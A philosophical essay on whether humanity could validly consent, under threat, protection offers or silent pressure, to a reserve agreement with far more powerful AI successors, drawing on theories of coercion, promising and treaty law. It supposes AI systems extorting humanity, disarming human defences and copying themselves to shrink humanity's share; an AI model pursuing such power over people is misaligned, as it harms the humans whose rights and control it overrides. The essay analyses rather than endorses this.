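Alan Wertheimer developed the most influential account of this kind. As Dougherty reports it, consent fails when someone proposes to make you worse off than you have a right to be unless you agree, and you could reasonably give in rather than suffer the consequences. Kiener (2019), in *Consent, Threats, and Offers*, quotes a similar "standard analysis" from Joseph Millum and Michael Garnett. On this analysis, a threat to withhold something the speaker owes you can also be coercive. That matters when the successors offer humanity protection, because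 they might owe it anyway.

Suppose the successors tell humanity to sign or lose Mars. They are behaving like the thief if Mars belongs to humanity, but more like the drug company if nobody owns Mars and they have as good a claim to it as anyone. We can't tell from the wording of the proposal which case applies.

Wertheimer's account has trouble with penalties that fall on someone else. In another of Dougherty's cases, a terrorist will set off a bomb in a city centre unless a farmer lets the terrorist pinch him. The explosion wouldn't violate any of the farmer's rights, but his consent to the pinch is surely invalid. The threat version would put many people in the farmer's position. Somebody in a deep shelter who expected to survive an attack might vote to sign purely to save everyone else.

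Pallikkathayil (2011), in *The Possibility of Choice*, focuses on the victim's options. She considers whether coercion leaves people unable to act, unable to consent, or unable to use their normative powers in general, meaning their powers to change rights and duties at will. Her own view is closest to the last. Consent requires a certain control over what happens, and people lack it when someone impermissibly restricts their options. The successors have removed the humans' option of both refusing and staying alive, just as the farmer has lost the option of refusing without an explosion.

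### The Complaint Principle

Dougherty starts from what people can say to each other after one has acted on the other's consent. Suppose a bully threatens to smash someone's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and she agrees. If she complains about the pinch, he can reply that she consented. But she can answer that he wronged her by using a threat to get her consent, so he can't rely on it. Her complaint about the pinch therefore stands.

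Dougherty generalizes this into the Complaint Principle. Consent is invalid, unless something special restores it, when three conditions hold:

1. The person consents only because someone is attaching a penalty to refusing.
2. The person has a legitimate complaint against anyone's making that penalty depend on their refusal.
3. The complaint is about how the penalty changes their incentives.

The first condition means that a threat doesn't affect the consent of people who would have agreed anyway. Suppose you invite your father to stay, and he then threatens to destroy your childhood possessions if you change your mind. If you want him to come regardless, he isn't trespassing when he arrives. Similarly, some people might be happy to settle for the Solar System whatever the alternative, and their consent could be valid even in the threat version. But once the successors had threatened everyone,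 it would be very hard to tell who those people were.

The second condition is about making the penalty conditional on refusal, which can be wrong even when imposing the penalty outright would be fine. Dougherty's example is a politician who has sent an email in racist language. The recipient may publish it, since the public has an interest in knowing. But threatening to publish it unless the politician grants an intimate favour is blackmail, and it invalidates his consent.

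A person can also have a complaint about a threat that was justified. If a gangster will kill a man unless he threatens a club owner, the man may be justified in making the threat, but any consent the owner gives under that threat is still invalid. Similarly, if the successors could show that forcing a quick settlement on humanity had prevented a terrible war, that might justify what they did, but they still could not claim that humanity had validly consented.

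The third condition excludes irrelevant wrongs. Suppose the customer who threatens a boycott is the club owner's husband, and she finds it humiliating to be threatened by him in public. He wrongs her, but her consent is valid because his threat to stay away gives her a legitimate reason to let him in. Likewise, the successors might make a fair offer in an insulting way without invalidating humanity's consent.

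The threat version meets all three conditions. Humans sign to avoid an attack, they have a right not to be attacked, and the attack is objectionable because of how it affects their choice. Wertheimer's and Pallikkathayil's accounts give the same result.

These accounts differ more about weak pressure. Wertheimer requires that giving in be reasonable, while Dougherty sees no reason to demand that the victim be unable to withstand the penalty. On Dougherty's view, even a small illegitimate penalty is enough to invalidate consent. *Consenting Under Coercion* (Bajaj and Tomlin 2023) explains that Dougherty's later work allows consent to be partially valid when the person receiving it has applied minor coercion. Acting on that consent is still wrong, but less gravely wrong. Enoch similarly argues that even if boxing is too harmful to be permissible, punching a willing opponent is much less bad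 than punching a stranger. If the successors threatened only a petty breach of what they owed humanity, a signature might make it less wrong for them to take the galaxies. The threat of extermination is too severe for consent to have even this partial effect.

### Pressure without a threat

In the silent-power version, nobody proposes to harm anyone. On the standard analysis, this isn't coercion, because coercion requires a proposal. But two cases from Dougherty suggest that consent can be invalid even without a proposal.

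In one case, a man knows that he will lose his temper and smash a woman's glasses if she doesn't let him pinch her. He warns her out of concern, without trying to control what she does, and she lets him. In another case, a man says nothing, but a woman lets him pinch her because a reliable witness has told her that he smashes the glasses of people who refuse him. The consent is invalid in both cases, so an intention to manipulate can't be what invalidates it. Each woman faces the same penalty as she would if the man had threatened her, and she has the same right not to have her glasses smashed.

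The silent-power version resembles the case of the man with a reputation, except that humans don't know how the successors would react. The 2019 paper assumes that people have accurate beliefs about what will happen if they refuse. In the 2020 paper, Dougherty drops that assumption and defends the Subjective Principle. Under this principle, consent is invalid if the person consents because they think there is some chance of a penalty for refusing, and that penalty would in fact be illegitimate. For example, a man who dances because somebody is pointing a gun at him is equally coerced whether or not the gun is loaded.

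Even a small chance of punishment could be enough to make humans sign if the stakes were high. Suppose someone thinks that losing the Solar System would be a thousand times as bad as giving up the galaxies. Then signing has the higher expected value whenever the chance of punishment is greater than one in a thousand. Humans could be nearly certain that the successors were harmless and still sign out of fear. This doesn't make every agreement with a powerful party invalid. Most people who take a job think there is some tiny chance that the employer would retaliate if they turned it down, but that isn't why they take it. Fear of retaliation might easily be why humans would agree to the reserve.

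Dougherty discusses a boss who offers an employee an undeserved benefit in return for sex. He may not mean it as a threat, and she keeps her job if she refuses. But she may reasonably infer that a boss who will break the rules to get what he wants might also break them to punish her. The successors' offer could have the same effect, because asking for the cosmos reveals that they want it, and humans then have to guess what the successors do to those who stand in their way.

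The main objection to the Subjective Principle is that it is hard on people who act in good faith. Imagine you ask a new roommate whether you can borrow her bread machine. She was bullied in her last apartment after refusing a similar request, and only because of that, she emails you to say yes. She then leaves for a retreat where nobody can reach her. You have never given her any cause for fear. Dougherty still thinks her consent is invalid, and admits that the principle rides "roughshod over the consent-receiver".

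Someone who rejects the principle for this reason might still accept the same verdict on the successors. Dougherty considers several narrower principles that add a condition about the person receiving consent. One requires that this person caused the fear or failed to dispel it, and another that they have specific evidence of it. The successors would probably meet both conditions, because humans are afraid of their power, and if they understand people at all they will know it. Only a principle that requires them to have intended the fear would excuse them, and the two glasses cases already count against that principle.

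Even if the successors mean well, their promise not to punish a refusal will reassure people only as far as people already trust them, unless someone can make them keep it. Giving humans the reserve first and asking for an answer later would be more convincing, which is one reason to prefer the unconditional version.

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* points out that most recent accounts of coercion focus on the person under pressure, while Mitchell Berman, Grant Lamond and Gideon Yaffe say more about the coercer's powers and activities. Their emphasis on the coercer suits a case where the pressure consists almost entirely of one side's power. But having power over someone is different from using it, and in the silent-power version it is unclear whether the successors have used theirs.

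### Danger from somebody else

The protection version needs further theory, because the danger comes from rivals but humans give permission to the successors. Dougherty begins with a case in which a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. The bystander can't stop the bully, so the woman asks the bystander to smash the teapot. She consents only because of the bully's threat, and she has an obvious complaint against him. But the bystander doesn't wrong her by doing as she asks, so her consent must be valid.

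Now suppose the bully will smash her glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. This time the request alone satisfies him, whether or not the stranger pinches her. She asks but doesn't want to be pinched, and a stranger who knew the situation would wrong her by pinching her.

Dougherty explains the difference with the Authorization Principle. A person's consent is valid if they sincerely authorize someone else to act on their behalf in circumstances the other person can't control. The woman with the teapot really wants the bystander to smash it, given what the bully will otherwise do, whereas the woman who asks for the pinch is only pretending to want it. Anyone who is the source of the threat can't rely on the principle, because a victim who could direct that person's conduct would have them drop the threat.

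Bajaj and Tomlin object that people don't normally need to want what they consent to. If a visitor asks to come in and you coldly answer "If you must", you have let him in while making it clear that you would prefer him to leave. They ask why consent should require a sincere request just because a third party is making threats. They think Dougherty has mixed up two things that a request does, which are to remove a duty not to act and to provide a reason to act.

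Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that consent under a third party's threat is valid if the options offered by the person receiving it include everything he has a duty to offer, and nothing autonomy-reducing that he has a duty not to offer. The bystander can't offer to save both the vase and the teapot, so he has done all he should. Bajaj and Tomlin reply that this condition has a strange consequence in cases like the unwanted pinch. If the stranger offers the woman the chance to make her request without being pinched, he has offered her everything he should, so her consent to the pinch seems to be valid as long as he doesn't act on it. They compare this to lending someone your car on Tuesday as long as he doesn't borrow it on Tuesday.

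They hold that consent under severe coercion from a third party is at most partially valid. It weakens the other person's duty without removing it, so the act is permissible only if there is also a strong independent reason for it. Most of their cases involve people coerced into sex. They think it would be insulting to call the sex fully consensual, even if it was necessary to save the victim's life. They conclude that the person who saved her acted permissibly but still wronged her.

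A critic might say that this takes away the victim's power to clear her rescuer of any wrong. Bajaj and Tomlin answer that the traditional view takes away a different power, the power to permit something and still have a complaint about it. Humans might well want that power, because they could then let the successors do what was needed to save the Solar System without conceding that everything was fine between the two groups.

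### Paying for protection

The rivals in the protection version demand nothing from humans and will come whether or not anyone refuses anything, so they aren't quite like the bully. A closer comparison is Enoch's case of a man who hires a bodyguard because a thug has threatened to beat him up. The man would have kept his money without the threat, but he clearly owes the bodyguard the fee.

Enoch explains this by arguing that we always consent to one thing rather than another. The man consents to paying rather than going unprotected, but not to paying rather than never having been threatened. Which comparison matters depends on what he was entitled to, and from whom. He has a right against the thug not to be threatened, but no right against the bodyguard that the thug leave him alone, so between him and the bodyguard the threat is just part of the circumstances.

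If the successors are like the bodyguard, humanity's consent is valid and the successors may take the galaxies in exchange for protection. The Authorization Principle wouldn't support this conclusion. Humans would sincerely want the successors to put defences around the Solar System to keep the rivals out, but they probably wouldn't want them to take four billion galaxies. If humans could direct the successors' conduct, they would choose the defences without giving up the galaxies, and the successors control what they demand in return.

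Bajaj and Tomlin's view, if extended to rivals who make no demands, leads to the same distinction. There is a very strong independent reason to build the defences, because they would save everybody's life. Unless the successors needed the galaxies to fight, there would be no such reason for taking them, and partially valid consent wouldn't be enough to justify it. So the successors' claim to the rest of the cosmos depends on whether they were entitled to require something in return for their help.

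If they sent the rivals themselves, they certainly weren't. Enoch says that when the bodyguard is "in cahoots" with the thug, the man's right not to be threatened holds against the bodyguard too. The relevant contrast is then between paying and being left alone, and he never consented to the first over the second. The protection version is now a version of the threat, which the rivals carry out.

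The case is harder if the successors didn't create the danger but could easily remove it. A bodyguard may charge for protection from a thug because he spends time on the job and may get hurt, but successors who vastly outmatched the attackers might defend one planetary system with almost no effort or risk. If someone standing on a pier with a lifebelt asks a drowning man for his house, most people would think he should just throw the lifebelt. On the standard analysis, threatening to withhold help you owe is coercive. So if the successors have a duty to rescue humans when they can do so this easily, "sign or we'll leave you to them" is a threat, and the consent is invalid for the same reason as in the threat version. The successors would then have no rightful claim to the galaxies, even if standing by is less bad than attacking.

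Someone who doubts that there is such a duty could reach a similar conclusion from the blackmail case. Even if the successors are free to stay out of other people's wars, humans might still have a complaint if the successors help only on condition that humans give up nearly everything. But Dougherty doesn't claim to fully explain why blackmail is wrong, so it is hard to say how far the comparison holds.

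In an intermediate case, Enoch imagines a bodyguard who isn't working with the thug but makes little effort to stop him, because the threats are good for business. He suggests that consent to pay him is valid to some degree. The successors might similarly defend the Solar System for a million years without ever eliminating the rivals. Even if they had nothing to do with the rivals, they might be responsible for humanity's weakness, for example if they had dismantled human defences on their way to power. David Zimmerman argued in 1981 that an offer can be coercive when the person making it has actively kept the other from being better off, as when an employer blocks every other job and then offers a badly paid one. Successors who disarmed humanity and then sold it protection would be doing much the same thing.

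### When refusal would change nothing

In the unconditional version, humans keep the Solar System whatever they answer, so there is no penalty for refusing and the Complaint Principle doesn't apply. But if they sign because they suspect the guarantee might quietly lapse after a refusal, they are in the same position as in the silent-power version.

Even if they do believe it, the successors will take the other galaxies anyway, so it isn't obvious what the successors are asking permission for. Dougherty explicitly sets aside consent that people give because they fear that refusing won't make a difference. The Complaint Principle is about penalties, and losing the galaxies isn't a penalty for refusal if humans would also lose them after accepting.

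Suppose a neighbour is going to walk across your lawn whatever you say, and he asks whether you mind. If you truly don't mind and say so, he doesn't wrong you. But if you mind a good deal and say "go ahead" because there is no point in arguing, your consent counts for little on Enoch's account. You had a right to refuse and have him stay off the grass, but you consented only to his crossing without an argument rather than after one, not to his crossing rather than staying off. Pallikkathayil's account also implies that your consent counts for little, since the neighbour has removed an option you were entitled to.

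This creates a dilemma for the unconditional version, because the signature seems to make no moral difference whether or not humans have a claim to some of the other galaxies. If they do, successors who would ignore a refusal are already denying them an option they have a right to, and consent given out of resignation doesn't release the successors from any duty. If they don't, the successors have no duty to be released from.

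The exception is people who would have agreed even if they could have stopped the expansion. Lacking that option didn't change their decision, so it shouldn't invalidate their consent, just as your father's threat didn't make him a trespasser. The successors could find out how many such people there were by giving humans a real veto and honoring the result. That would be a much more generous offer than any of the four versions, none of which includes a veto.

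Refusing could still matter even if it couldn't block anything. Bajaj and Tomlin argue that consent affects who has been wronged, and how, as well as what people may do. If you tell the neighbour that you do mind and he crosses the lawn anyway, he owes you an apology. Humans who refused the unconditional offer would keep whatever complaint they had about the galaxies, and could raise it later if the successors became willing to listen. That gives them some reason not to sign merely out of politeness.

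### Where the accounts differ

The table sets out what three of these approaches imply for each version of the offer.

| Version | Rights baseline | Complaint and Subjective Principles | Contrastive consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Invalid | Invalid, except for people who would have agreed anyway | Invalid |
| Silent-power | Not coerced, because nobody proposes any harm | Invalid if fear of punishment led people to sign | Invalid if people signed only to avoid the risk of punishment |
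| Protection | Valid unless the successors owed humans protection | Valid unless humans have a complaint about the price | Valid unless humans had a right to the successors' help without paying |
| Unconditional | Valid | Valid if people believe the guarantee | Valid only for people who would have agreed with a veto, if humans had a claim to the rest |

The disagreement over the silent-power version is mostly about what counts as duress, and Dougherty's glasses cases are a good reason to reject the rights baseline there. The other disagreements depend on what humans were entitled to before the successors made any offer. Even the verdict on the threat version assumes, against Hobbes, that humans have a right not to be attacked, and their claims to Mars and the galaxies are much less settled than that right.

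The possible baselines are far apart. If humans have a right only to their lives and the Earth, the rest of the Solar System is a gift, and the successors could attach conditions to it. Or everyone might have an equal claim to the reachable cosmos. If only living humans count, they get all of its roughly four billion galaxies. If the successors count too, and there are a thousand of them for each human, humanity's share is about four million galaxies. With a billion successors for each human, it is about four. Under this rule, AI successors could shrink humanity's share by copying themselves, unless the rule fixed the number of claimants at some earlier date.

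Humanity's agreement to accept the Solar System can't show which of these baselines is correct, because whether the agreement is valid depends on the baseline. The two sides couldn't solve this by first negotiating over the baseline, because humans would face the same successors in that negotiation, and whether they had freely accepted its result would depend on what they were entitled to if the talks failed.

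## Whom a coerced agreement binds

A reserve agreement would contain promises as well as permission. Even if duress stops it from releasing the successors from any duty, the agreement might still create new duties for one side or both.

Promises also need a different test from consent. In Dougherty's example, a customer threatens to slander a nightclub unless the owner lets him into the VIP area. The test of her consent is whether he wrongs her by going in, but if he makes her promise him something, the test is whether she wrongs him by breaking her word. David Owens, in a 2007 paper (abstract on PhilPeople), calls a promise invalid when breaking it doesn't wrong the person who received it. Suppose humans sign under threat, promising the successors that they will stay in the Solar System, and a century later some of them set out for another star. If the promise was invalid, they don't wrong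 the successors by leaving.

### Does the victim have to keep the promise?

Hobbes thought that a prisoner who promises a ransom to save his life has to pay it. Most philosophers now think he doesn't, and many hold that a coerced agreement isn't really an agreement. Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, rejects both of these later claims. She imagines that Ben agrees to marry Emily while Emily's father points a shotgun at him. If a friend asks why he agreed, Ben can sensibly answer that he had no choice, which explains why he agreed without denying that he did. Ben decided to agree, unlike a woman who unknowingly signs a contract because a trickster has covered the text and asked for her autograph.

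Gilbert thinks every real agreement creates an obligation because of how agreements work. Suppose Mike and Jane agree that he will walk the dog at three and she will feed it at five. Gilbert calls this a joint decision. Someone who decides alone to eat in the cafeteria can drop the plan by changing her mind, but Mike can't cancel a joint decision without Jane. He has a reason to act that he can't remove by himself, and in that sense he has an obligation, as does Ben.

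This obligation doesn't settle what Ben should do. When an intruder with a knife makes Emily agree to sit still while he rampages through the house, she may have a moral duty to escape as soon as he leaves the room. Gilbert grants that a coercer may have no moral right to have the agreement kept, and that the victim may be morally entitled to go back on her word. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, gives some support to the idea that one can have an obligation one ought not to fulfil. Like the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, he thinks such obligations are quite ordinary, as when you have promised to meet a friend for lunch but your child needs a lift home.

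Gilbert's obligation gives the successors very little, because if they have no moral right to have the agreement kept, it is hard to see what complaint they would have about the travellers. Her account also implies that only the intruder can release Emily from her obligation, although Emily may break it. Gilbert does explain why a conqueror might want a pledge from captives he already controls. People who believe they have agreed to something feel some pull to do it even when nobody is watching, which would help make a reserve stable, whether or not it was legitimate.

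Chwang, in *On Coerced Promises*, accepts that people can make promises under coercion, but denies that those promises give them any new moral reason to act. In his main example, a mugger finds that his victim has no cash and makes her promise to mail him some the next day. He is about to leave the country for good, so he won't be able to punish her if she doesn't. Chwang thinks her promise gives her no moral reason to send the money, not even a weak one that the wrongness of the threat outweighs. People value promising because it lets them take on obligations by their own choice, and the mugger has forced this promise on her. By contrast, a diabetic who urgently needs sugar, and promises to pay a shopkeeper tomorrow for orange juice today, does acquire a new reason to pay, because his need comes from his illness and not from anyone's threat.

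A person can already have a duty to do what they were coerced into promising. Chwang imagines a boy who tramples another child's sandcastle, and whose mother threatens to shoot him unless he promises to apologize. If he never apologizes, he has failed to make amends, but he hasn't committed the separate wrong of breaking a promise. Similarly, humans might have good reasons to leave a galaxy alone once successors are living there, but a promise made under threat wouldn't add to those reasons.

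Surrender is a harder case for Chwang, because an army that waves a white flag and then attacks seems to act dishonourably. He answers that whether a surrender binds depends on whether the winner had a right to go on fighting. French citizens deciding whether to resist the Nazi occupation could reasonably say that their country's surrender had no moral force, since Germany had no right to annihilate France. But if a country starts an unjust war and is about to lose, the winner may be entitled to keep fighting, and its proposal to stop in return for surrender is then an offer that can create a binding promise. So Chwang's view, like most accounts of duress, depends on a refusal baseline.

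He also points out that real victors keep their weapons. The loser goes on obeying mainly because the victor could attack again, not because of the promise. Humanity's promise to stay in the Solar System would be similar, because the successors could punish a breach at any time. But humans couldn't punish the successors for breaking their promise to stay out, so a great deal would depend on whether the successors thought promises were binding.

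Chwang's explanation works best when the coercer dictates the promise. Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, separates these "scripted" promises from ones that the victim initiates. A racketeer demands $500 a week from a shop owner, hinting that someone may burn down her shop if she doesn't pay. She refuses, but says she needs a new clerk and promises to hire his son if that will keep her shop safe. Shiffrin thinks the shop owner has a substantial moral reason to keep this promise. She helped to write the terms, and by accepting them the racketeer acknowledged that she had her own point of view. If she keeps her word, the two may begin to trust each other, and he may return to moral society. But he still has no standing to demand that she hire his son, and Shiffrin thinks courts shouldn't enforce the promise.

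In all four versions of the reserve offer, the successors propose the terms. If humanity made the first proposal, its promises might count as initiated rather than scripted. This could plausibly happen, since humans wrote all the existing proposals for a reserve. But patient successors could exploit the distinction by saying nothing and waiting for frightened people to suggest a boundary. Shiffrin counts a promise as scripted even if the coercer dictates it indirectly, which may cover this case, but it isn't clear where indirect dictation ends. Her view also awkwardly implies that a resourceful victim has more reason to keep her promise than one who just repeats the coercer's words.

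Saprai (2019), in *Promising Under Duress*, thinks Shiffrin concedes too little to Hobbes. He argues that coerced promises give the coercer a right to performance, and that accepting this makes moral progress more likely. As Shiffrin describes his argument, other considerations can override this right, and he draws support for it from contract law. A contract made under duress is voidable rather than void, so it stands unless the victim cancels it, which Saprai takes as a sign that even a scripted promise has some moral force.

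Shiffrin asks what could override such a right, if the threat itself isn't enough. The victim's change of mind can't, because then her promise would be no more than a statement of intention. If any serious loss to her is enough, the right is almost worthless, since coercers rarely bother to extract promises that victims lose nothing by keeping. And if only an enormous loss is enough, a coercer can profit by squeezing his victim "just hard enough but no harder." This last rule would be especially bad for humanity. If Bostrom is right that most people would be nearly as happy with one galaxy as with a hundred, the successors could extort almost the whole cosmos without imposing a loss that people would feel as enormous.

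Shiffrin's objection seems to rule out a right to whatever the coercer dictated. The law's treatment of duress needs another explanation, and the one she offers is also relevant to what the successors would owe.

### The promise that nobody extorted

None of these arguments about victims excuses the coercer. In the threat version, the successors chose the terms and nobody threatened them, so they could hardly claim that their promise to leave the Solar System alone was involuntary. Locke held that a conqueror's grants bind him even if the promises he extorted don't bind the conquered.

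Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, offer an explanation that fits this one-sided result. Drawing on the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, they argue that a person who gets consent by improper pressure disqualifies himself from claiming rights under it. They compare him to a police officer who tortures a suspect into confessing and can't use the confession, even though the suspect did say the words. The victim of duress has done nothing to disqualify herself, so she can either refuse to perform or waive the objection and keep the contract in force.

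The successors have a good reply. They promised humans the Solar System in exchange for everything else, and it seems unfair to hold them to that promise if humans don't have to give up everything else. Gilbert's theory supports them. She thinks the obligations in an ordinary agreement depend on each other. If Jane and Mike agree that she will feed the dog and he will walk it, Jane no longer has to feed it under the agreement once Mike has failed to walk it. If they had made two separate promises, Jane would still have to keep hers after Mike broke his, and Gilbert thinks everyday agreements don't work that way.

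The reply's success depends partly on the difference between void and voidable agreements. Shiffrin illustrates it with *Austin v. Loral*, a New York case from 1971. Loral was a subcontractor for the Navy and depended on parts from Austin. Shortly before a delivery was due, Austin threatened to break its contract unless Loral paid more and gave it a second contract on very favourable terms. Loral gave in because it couldn't replace Austin without losing money and damaging its reputation with the Navy. If duress made the second contract void, Loral couldn't have compelled Austin to perform it. Because duress makes a contract only voidable, Loral could wait and decide whether it was worth holding Austin to the bargain. Courts treat some illegal or immoral contracts as void because they regard both parties as equally responsible. Voidability suits duress better because it gives only the side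 with a complaint the power to cancel.

So humanity could insist on the reserve even though the successors extorted the agreement. But humans who did so would have to keep their own side of it, just as Loral couldn't have kept Austin's parts and refused to pay for them. Because the agreement is voidable, humans could accept all of it or reject all of it.

The value of that choice depends on what humans had a right to beforehand. Suppose they had a right to the Earth but not to Mars. If the agreement is void, the successors must leave the Earth alone but may take Mars. If it is voidable and humans keep it, humans get Mars as well but give up whatever claim they had to other galaxies. If humans cancel it, they keep that claim, but the successors may take Mars. The successors may not attack in any of these cases, because their duty not to kill people does not come from the agreement.

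The one-sided result is therefore secure for whatever the successors owed humans anyway. It needs further support for anything extra, such as Mars in this example, and reliance may provide some. Chwang describes a man who wrongly but reasonably believes that a neighbour has promised to help him move. The neighbour has some moral reason to help, because the man is counting on him. Gilbert similarly holds that someone who leads another person to believe they have an agreement is responsible for the damage if that person relies on it. If humans dismantled their defences or built cities on Mars because the successors had promised to stay away, the successors would have a duty not to leave them worse off for it, even if the agreement was void.

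The successors' own reliance on humanity's promise would deserve much less weight, because they would have obtained the promise with a threat. But successors who had no part in the threat might later settle a distant galaxy in good faith. Chwang and Shiffrin both allow that innocent reliance can give someone a moral reason to do what they promised under coercion. Humans might therefore owe those settlers some consideration, though not the whole galaxy.

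The exchange objection disappears if the successors promise the reserve separately, regardless of what humans promise, as they roughly do in the unconditional version. Humans could then refuse to renounce the galaxies and still hold the successors to their promise.

### Hume's powerless creatures

Everything so far assumes that the successors can have duties of justice to humans at all. Hume doubted that the strong have such duties to beings who are weak enough. In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that rules about property and promises bind people only because they are useful. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would bother with property. After a shipwreck, survivors may seize whatever will save them, regardless of who owned it.

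Hume then imagines rational creatures living among human beings. They are so much weaker in body and mind that they can't resist us or ever make us feel their resentment. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but we would have no duties of justice to them. They could own nothing that we weren't free to take: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". We wouldn't form a society with them, because society requires some degree of equality and they would have to obey our commands.

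If humans were in the place of these creatures, a guaranteed reserve would be impossible. Humans would live in the Solar System only as long as the successors allowed it, and a treaty wouldn't change that. Hume thinks people should keep their promises because this secures the mutual trust that society needs, but successors who never needed anything from humans would gain little from their trust. So the successors' promise might not bind them either, regardless of which side had coerced the other. They would still owe humans gentle treatment, but they could meet that duty by moving everyone to a comfortable habitat elsewhere without asking.

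Humans who could still sabotage the successors' machines wouldn't quite fit Hume's description. But this makes the theory look worse, because humans would have rights only as long as they could do damage, and the successors could end their own duties of justice by disarming them. That would give humans a strong reason to keep a weapon and the successors a strong reason to take it away.

Hume also shows how easily the powerful can persuade themselves that they are dealing with such creatures. He says that Europeans' superiority over the people he calls "barbarous Indians" tempted them to see those people this way, and that they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He doesn't question the superiority, but his wording suggests that the Europeans were mistaken about what it allowed them to do. Successors would probably be right about how much stronger than humans they were,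 but they might still be wrong to think that humans had become harmless, or that harmless beings have no claims.

His theory might protect humans indirectly if there were many successors. He describes justice spreading as separate societies find it useful to deal with one another. Successors who traded among themselves might want a general rule against seizing what weaker parties hold, because any of them could one day be the weaker one. But a rule with an exception for humans might suit them just as well.

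### Duties that don't depend on strength

Another reply is that the successors, having asked for humanity's agreement, can't use it to gain rights over humans while denying that it gives them duties. Kiener and Patterson draw on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who argues that when one person holds another to account, each has to recognize the other as someone who can make claims and answer them. If the successors want humanity's promise to bind, they must treat humans as able to take on duties to them, so they can't say that humans are unable to hold them to anything in return. If humans are instead like Hume's creatures, with no property and no rights against the successors, their signature gives the successors nothing they didn't already have.

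This doesn't help against successors who never ask for an agreement. Shiffrin, writing about whether we may lie to people who lie to us, gives a more general reason to reject Hume's view. She holds that we owe people respect because of their moral capacities, not because they reliably use them, so we still owe it to a wrongdoer who gives us nothing in return. If that is right, it would be strange for someone to lose their claim to respect just by being weak. Humans in a reserve could still reason, make promises and understand when somebody had wronged them. A follower of Hume could accept this and say that it calls for kindness rather than justice, so we would still have to connect Shiffrin's claim about respect to particular rights, such as a right to a place to live.

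An account based on interests can make that connection. Owens says obligations get their weight from the interests they protect. He also points out that parents have to feed their children whether or not they promised to, and a baby can't resist anyone or make its resentment felt. People have an interest in more than gentle treatment. They need to know that the place where they live will still be theirs in a hundred years, or they can't sensibly plan cities or decide where to raise children. Permission that the successors could withdraw at will wouldn't meet that need, however kind they were.

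If interests matter, though, the successors' interests matter too, and there may be far more successors than humans. With the rest of the reachable cosmos to use, they would hardly ever need the Solar System more than humans do, but they might think they did. An example from Gilbert shows why a promise could make a difference then. Sally is out walking when a child falls and breaks an arm, and she has an obligation to help at once. A minute later an elderly person nearby has a heart attack, and Gilbert thinks Sally's obligation to help the child at once disappears. An obligation that comes from an agreement doesn't disappear like this. Sally might be right to break an agreement to save a life, but she would still be breaking it. If the successors had only a duty to respond to human needs, they could decide that a more urgent need had replaced it and take the Solar System without thinking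 they had broken faith with anyone. If they had promised to stay out, taking it would break the promise, and humans would have a complaint about that.

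## Treaties made under force and treaties on unequal terms

Until the twentieth century, international law held that a peace treaty bound a defeated state even if that state had signed only to avoid something worse. Under the present rule, a treaty is void if unlawful force produced it. Like the parties to a reserve agreement, and unlike muggers and shopkeepers, states have no government above them to make them keep their promises.

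### The older rule

Rasmussen's *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (2025) takes the main argument for the older rule from the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui. Burlamaqui reasoned that if a state couldn't count on its enemy to keep a peace treaty, it would have no reason to negotiate one, and could reach a "solid peace" only through the enemy's "total and entire destruction".

This is close to Hobbes's worry that captors would kill prisoners whose promises didn't bind. If both arguments are right, the loser also has an interest in being able to make binding promises, because a believable promise may be all it has to trade.

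Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist who wrote *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), accepted the rule with a reservation. He wrote that someone who extorts a concession in an unjust war may not keep it "with a safe Conscience", or force the other side to stand by the agreement. But he considered this a moral defect that left the treaty legally intact. He presumed that any war was lawful if a legitimate sovereign had declared and waged it, so in practice nobody could challenge the peace that followed. Rasmussen gives the example of the Partitions of Poland, in which Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up the country. Contemporaries were shocked but didn't doubt that the partitions were legal.

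On Grotius's view, then, the law could make a conquest secure without making it rightful. The same would be true of a reserve agreement that relied only on Burlamaqui's argument. Everyone might have good reason to treat it as binding, even people who thought the successors had no right to what they got.

### From the Pact of Paris to Article 52

The older rule made sense only while war was a lawful way to settle disputes. States gave up that use of war in the Pact of Paris of 1928, which 62 countries eventually ratified. If State X may not attack State Y, it is hard to see why a promise Y makes only because it fears X's attack should bind Y. The international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht predicted in 1927 that treaty law could not keep ignoring duress when contract law recognized it.

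The first test came in 1931, when Japan occupied Manchuria, where it soon set up the puppet state of Manchukuo. No other power was ready to drive Japan out. The United States instead announced that it would not recognize any change in legal rights made by means contrary to the Pact, a policy known as the Stimson Doctrine after Secretary of State Henry Stimson. In March 1932 the Assembly of the League of Nations declared that its members had a duty not to recognize any "situation, treaty or agreement" produced in that way.

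Two events in 1938 further weakened the case for the older rule. Germany annexed Austria with its troops already inside the country, and the Munich Agreement, approved by Britain and France, required Czechoslovakia to give up the Sudetenland. Rasmussen concludes that if threats could produce binding treaties, a strong state could turn military advantage into legal title without fighting, and that giving in had not brought the weaker side peace, even though peace was supposed to be the reason for letting coerced treaties bind.

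After the Second World War, lawyers mostly agreed that the law should reject coerced treaties, but they disagreed about how. Lauterpacht, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on treaties, wanted them to be void. His successors, Gerald Fitzmaurice and Humphrey Waldock, preferred to make them voidable, so that only the coerced state could cancel them. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the rules, sided with Lauterpacht. Representatives of 103 countries debated its draft in 1968 and 1969, which led to Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The article makes a treaty void if its conclusion was "procured by the threat or use of force" in violation of the principles of the UN Charter.

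### Force, unlawfulness, causation and voidness

Article 52 applies to states, so it wouldn't govern an agreement between humanity and its successors. It is still the most developed rule we have for coerced agreements between parties without a common government. Rasmussen divides it into four elements, and each is relevant to the reserve.

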